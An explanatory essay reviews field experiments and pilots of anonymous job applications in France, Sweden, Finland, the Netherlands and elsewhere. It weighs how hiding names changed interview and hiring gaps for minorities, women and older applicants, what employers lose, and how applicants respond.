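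Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, found that firms became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the resumes were anonymous. "Minority" here means people from immigrant families or deprived neighbourhoods. The three economists gave these approximate chances of an interview in their final report, *Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme* (2011):

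| | Ordinary resume | Anonymous resume |
|---|---|---|
| Minority candidates | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
| Other candidates | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |

The gap grew from about 2.5 percentage points to about 12. The ratio of the two rates, which is the measure used in the four-fifths rule, fell from 0.8 to 0.27. Differences between firms are unlikely to explain the change, because Pôle emploi assigned the resumes at random.

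Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that firms chose whether to take part. Managers who reject applicants with North African names have little reason to volunteer for a scheme that hides names, while managers who already try to interview such applicants may like the idea. If mostly the latter signed up, the trial hid names from managers who had been using them to help these applicants.

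The other explanation is that a name can change how a recruiter reads the rest of a resume. Suppose a recruiter starts every candidate at ten points, takes off four for two years without work, and interviews anyone with at least seven. If a candidate with this gap has a foreign name, the recruiter suspects that other employers turned her away unfairly and takes off only two points, so she scores eight and gets an interview. Without the name, the recruiter has no reason to excuse the gap and takes off all four points, so she scores six and doesn't get an interview.

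The effect of a government making anonymity compulsory would depend on which explanation is more important. If the wrong firms volunteered, compulsion could solve the problem. If recruiters lost context that they had been using generously, compulsion would take that context away from every generous recruiter in the country, though it would still help candidates whose recruiters had been harsh. The two explanations overlap, since excusing a gap in someone's work history is one way of favouring them.

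### Gothenburg

The Swedish city of Gothenburg tried anonymous applications earlier, from October 2004 to June 2006, mainly to help immigrants get municipal jobs. Two city districts used them, and a third kept its normal procedure for comparison. Applicants in the first two districts filled in a form about their education and experience, with instructions to leave out anything that revealed gender or ethnicity, including the name of their school. About 11% of the forms included the place of education anyway.

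For *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007) collected data on 3,529 applicants for 109 openings and recorded how well each person's qualifications matched the ad. The table shows the gaps in percentage points between applicants with similar qualifications. A minus sign means the group did worse than men or than applicants of Swedish origin.

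| | Normal procedure | Anonymous procedure | Estimated effect of anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, interview | −6.0 | +2.8 | +8.8 |
| Non-Western applicants, interview | −8.9 | −0.4 | +8.4 |
| Women, job offer | −3.8 | +2.9 | +6.7 |
| Non-Western applicants, job offer | −2.1 | −2.4 | −0.3 |

Women and non-Western applicants both gained at the interview stage, and the remaining gaps under the anonymous procedure were small enough to be due to chance. Women also got more job offers, but non-Western applicants, whom the city had set out to help, did not. Later researchers usually cite the published version, Åslund and Skans (2012).

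Among people who reached an interview, anonymity appeared to raise women's chance of an offer, relative to men's, by 24 percentage points. This is hard to explain, because the interviewers met the candidates and had their full files, so they knew each candidate's gender. The women who reached an interview may have been stronger candidates, or managers in the anonymous districts may already have been keener to hire women. If the managers differed, part of the estimated effect isn't due to anonymity. The city didn't assign districts at random, and the two anonymous ones were among seven districts and offices that had expressed interest.

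Unlike in France, personnel offices decided to take part, and the managers who did the hiring had no direct say. That may be one reason the interview results differ so much. In a survey after the pilot, 60% of the managers who had used anonymous applications viewed them negatively, and 24% viewed them positively.

### How the gap reopened at interview

A person's chance of a job offer is the product of two rates:

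offers per applicant = interviews per applicant × offers per interview

If a larger share of applicants get interviews but the share who get offers stays the same, the share of interviewees who get offers must have fallen. An example with 1,000 applicants of Swedish origin and 1,000 equally qualified non-Western applicants shows how large the fall can be. It assumes that 20% of the Swedish-origin group get interviews and 5% get offers under either procedure, which is close to the averages in Gothenburg, and applies the estimated gaps to the non-Western group.

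| | Interviews | Offers | Offers per interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish origin, either procedure | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Non-Western, normal procedure | 111 | 29 | 26% |
| Non-Western, anonymous procedure | 196 | 26 | 13% |

Under the normal procedure, non-Western applicants who reach an interview do as well as anyone else, so the whole gap arises at shortlisting. Under the anonymous procedure, another 85 of them get interviews but the number of offers hardly changes, so their success rate at interview halves.

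The interviewers may have discriminated against people whom the old procedure would have screened out earlier, or the extra interviewees may have been weaker on something the form didn't show, such as spoken Swedish. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities. Only 167 applicants got offers, too few to establish whether the gap in offers changed. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of anonymity on non-Western applicants' offers runs from about −4.2 to +3.6 percentage points, which includes the 2.1-point gain that would have closed the gap.

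The evidence is clearer for age. David Neumark obtained a national restaurant chain's hiring records from a lawsuit, as The Register's *Having trouble finding a job in your 40s?* (2020) reported. The chain had used two hiring procedures. In one, it learned applicants' ages along with their other information and made far fewer offers to older people. In the other, it chose interviewees from detailed online applications that didn't reveal age. In *Age Discrimination in Hiring* (2024), Neumark found that under the second procedure older applicants got their fair share of interviews but fewer offers after meeting the interviewers. He considers the combined evidence consistent with age discrimination.

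When anonymity removes a gap in interviews, the gap doesn't always reopen in job offers. Bøg and Kranendonk (2011) studied a trial of anonymous applications in the Dutch city of Nijmegen in *Labor Market Discrimination of Minorities? Yes, But Not in Job Offers*. Minority applicants got fewer interviews under the normal procedure, anonymity removed that gap, and neither procedure produced a gap in offers. In The Hague, more minority applicants also succeeded at interview during a 2016 pilot, according to DutchNews.nl's *The Hague city council to introduce anonymous job applications* (2016), although the research firm Motivaction found it hard to tell whether anonymity was the cause.

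### Recruiters who had been favouring the group

The French and Swedish results are easier to reconcile once the gap between two groups is split into two parts:

gap with names = gap due to the rest of the file + effect of knowing the group

gap without names = gap due to the rest of the file

Hiding the names removes the last term of the first line, so a group gains if recruiters had been penalising it (a negative term) and loses if they had been favouring it (a positive term). The effect of knowing the group was about −8.5 points (−8.9 minus −0.4) for non-Western applicants' interviews in Gothenburg, and between +9 and +10 points (−2.5 minus −12) for minority candidates in France.

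French recruiters with ordinary resumes still interviewed minority candidates slightly less often than others. Names had been partly offsetting a larger gap due to the rest of the file, although the remaining gap would have suggested that names were hurting minorities. An employer therefore can't tell from interview rates alone whether seeing names makes its own recruiters more or less likely to interview minority candidates.

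Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency organised a pilot with eight companies and public employers in 2010 and 2011. *Anonymous job applications in Europe* (Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann, 2012) describes it alongside the French, Dutch and Swedish trials. The effects depended on each employer's earlier hiring practices. Anonymity could reduce discrimination where it had existed, had little effect where there had been none, and could hinder employers that had been trying to recruit more women or immigrants. All the employers had volunteered, so the pilot can't show how anonymity would work at firms unwilling to take part.

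*Anonymous job applications of fresh PhD economists* (2012), by the same three economists, reports a randomised experiment with new economics PhDs applying to a European research institution. Women were more likely than men to get an interview with ordinary applications, but this advantage disappeared when applications were anonymous.

The Australian government's behavioural economics team found a similar pattern in *Going blind to see more clearly* (2017). More than 2,100 public servants from 14 agencies shortlisted invented candidates for a senior job, and the team randomly decided whether each reviewer saw names and other identifying details. Reviewers who saw them were 2.9% more likely to shortlist women and 3.2% less likely to shortlist men than reviewers who didn't. They also favoured candidates from ethnic minorities, Indigenous women most. Removing these details would have made the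 shortlists less diverse.

The exercise had no consequences for anyone's career, and the public servants may have guessed its purpose, so they may have been on their best behaviour. They might not favour the same candidates when choosing a future colleague. But whatever the reason for a preference, removing names makes it harder to act on. In a Canadian pilot, for which federal departments had also volunteered, the Public Service Commission (2018) found that hiding names had no net benefit or disadvantage for visible minorities at screening.

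IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review updated in 2025, concludes that anonymity can reduce discrimination only where discrimination is high. In a Dutch test described by DutchNews.nl, the government's social research institute sent 504 applications for 176 vacancies. Applicants with Dutch names got interviews 34% of the time, compared with 23% for Hindustani names and 19% for Moroccan ones. Anonymity could remove a large penalty at employers like these, but a public agency with a diversity target may have no penalty to remove.

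### A pilot that managers couldn't opt out of

A trial in Helsinki partly tests the idea that the French trial went wrong because firms volunteered. From February to December 2020, the city chose 13 job titles, such as youth worker and administrative assistant, for anonymous hiring. Individual managers did not decide whether to take part. The personnel department sent them summaries of applications that left out names, addresses, ages, language skills and schools, and gave the length of each job but not its dates.

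Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola (2023), in *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, compared these jobs with the city's other jobs before and during the pilot. The chance of an interview for applicants with foreign-sounding first names rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to applicants with Finnish names. This is about the size of the original gap (4.0% against 8.3%), but only marginally significant. Their chance of getting the job rose by 7.2 points, which is highly significant. Unlike in Gothenburg, the gain lasted through the interview. Anonymity had no clear effect on women's chances, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

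The hiring estimate is somewhat suspect because it is larger than the gap it is supposed to have closed. Before the pilot, 5.0% of applicants with Finnish names and 0.7% of those with foreign names got these jobs. Only 930 people had applied, roughly an eighth of them with foreign names, so 0.7% is about one person.

The overall recorded hiring rate for these job titles also fell, from 4.3% before the pilot (40 of 930 applicants) to 2.2% during it (62 of 2,773). More people applied for each job, and managers more often failed to record whom they had hired. If both groups' chances had halved, the gap would have shrunk from 4.3 points to 2.15 without anyone treating foreign names differently. This can explain only part of the 7.2-point change, but it suggests that the estimate is too large.

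The share of hires with foreign names avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many people applied. It rose by 7.7 percentage points when each opening counts equally, which is not statistically significant, and by a significant 14.7 points when each person hired counts equally. The increase is encouraging, but there were only 62 hires, so a few different decisions could change the result.

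The personnel staff made the summaries by hand, and Kanninen and colleagues could verify that only 44 of the 99 recruitments were actually anonymous. They counted all 99 as part of the pilot, which is the safer choice because departments that failed to anonymise may have differed from those that succeeded.

In 2021, Helsinki let managers choose whether to hire anonymously. Those who did were younger, more likely to speak Finnish as their first language, and less likely to be women. During the pilot, these characteristics hadn't predicted which recruitments were anonymous. Kanninen and colleagues have no measure of how much any manager discriminates, so they can't say whether the volunteers were the ones who discriminated least. But they show that a voluntary scheme reaches a different set of managers from a compulsory one, which the first explanation of the French result requires.

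### What employers lose

A recruiter who can't see an applicant's school, language skills or dates of employment has less information and may make worse choices. Åslund and Nordström Skans give the example of an immigrant with a degree from a prestigious university and an international career, who will probably look less impressive when the form hides both. In their data, having the type of education the ad asked for mattered more under the anonymous procedure.

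The evidence so far doesn't show that employers end up with worse staff. In Helsinki, people hired for the pilot jobs earned an estimated €219 more over their first 11 months than they otherwise would have, on a total of about €24,000. The margin of error is about €2,800, so the true change could be more than 10% in either direction. Pay and time in the job are also rough measures of job performance.

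Academic conferences offer a better measure of quality because papers' later citations can be counted. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) describes an experiment in which reviewers' scores predicted citations and publication equally well whether or not the reviewers could see the authors' names. The papers that each group of reviewers would have accepted also did about equally well. However, a conference paper contains all the work being judged, while a resume only summarises a candidate's work, so hiding part of a resume may reduce accuracy more.

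Blommaert and Coenders (2024), in *The effects of and support for anonymous job application procedures*, found in a large Dutch study that minority applicants were more likely to get an interview when everyone filled in a standard anonymous form than when staff removed details from ordinary applications by hand. Using a word list is closer to manual removal, because it starts from a document written without anonymity in mind, whereas a form collects only the details that the employer has decided to use. Many managers in the study saw no need for either method, because they doubted that anyone in their organisation discriminated.

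### Applicants who know that the process is blind

Applicants respond to anonymity too, if the ad mentions it. In Helsinki, the pilot ads drew about 5.7 more applications each than the earlier figure of 19, and women's share rose by about six percentage points. The share of applicants with foreign names fell by about three points, though this may be due to chance. In Gothenburg, the anonymous jobs had about half as many applicants per opening as the comparison jobs (23 against 45). Applicants there had to fill in an extra form, while in Helsinki the personnel staff anonymized the applications.

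*More Than Bias Reduction?* (2026) reports that potential applicants preferred anonymised resumes to standard forms, and liked traditional resumes least. In *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million applications through a French service that let job seekers decide whether the recruiter would see their name. About 20% still chose to reveal it, and women did so slightly more often than men.

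Boring and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which participants played recruiters or candidates for a coding task and were paid according to their decisions. Recruiters who saw gender were less likely to hire women than other candidates with the same resume, especially among top performers. Women were more willing to apply when the resume hid gender and age, while men applied equally often either way.

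Next, the researchers told every candidate, truthfully, that a recruiter had turned them down. Women and older people became much less willing to apply again if the recruiter had seen a blind resume than if the resume had shown their gender and age. A woman rejected by a recruiter who knew her gender can blame prejudice, but a blind rejection seems to reflect her ability. Since most applications end in rejection, an employer that advertises blind hiring could attract more women at first and lose some of them later. The experiment measured one rejection in a simulated job market, so it can't show how large this loss would be over a real job search.

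Even so, when Boring and colleagues combined both sides of their simulated market, the people hired through the blind process were at least as skilled on average, and women and older people were at least as well represented among them. The estimated benefits were largest when employers hired only a small share of applicants.
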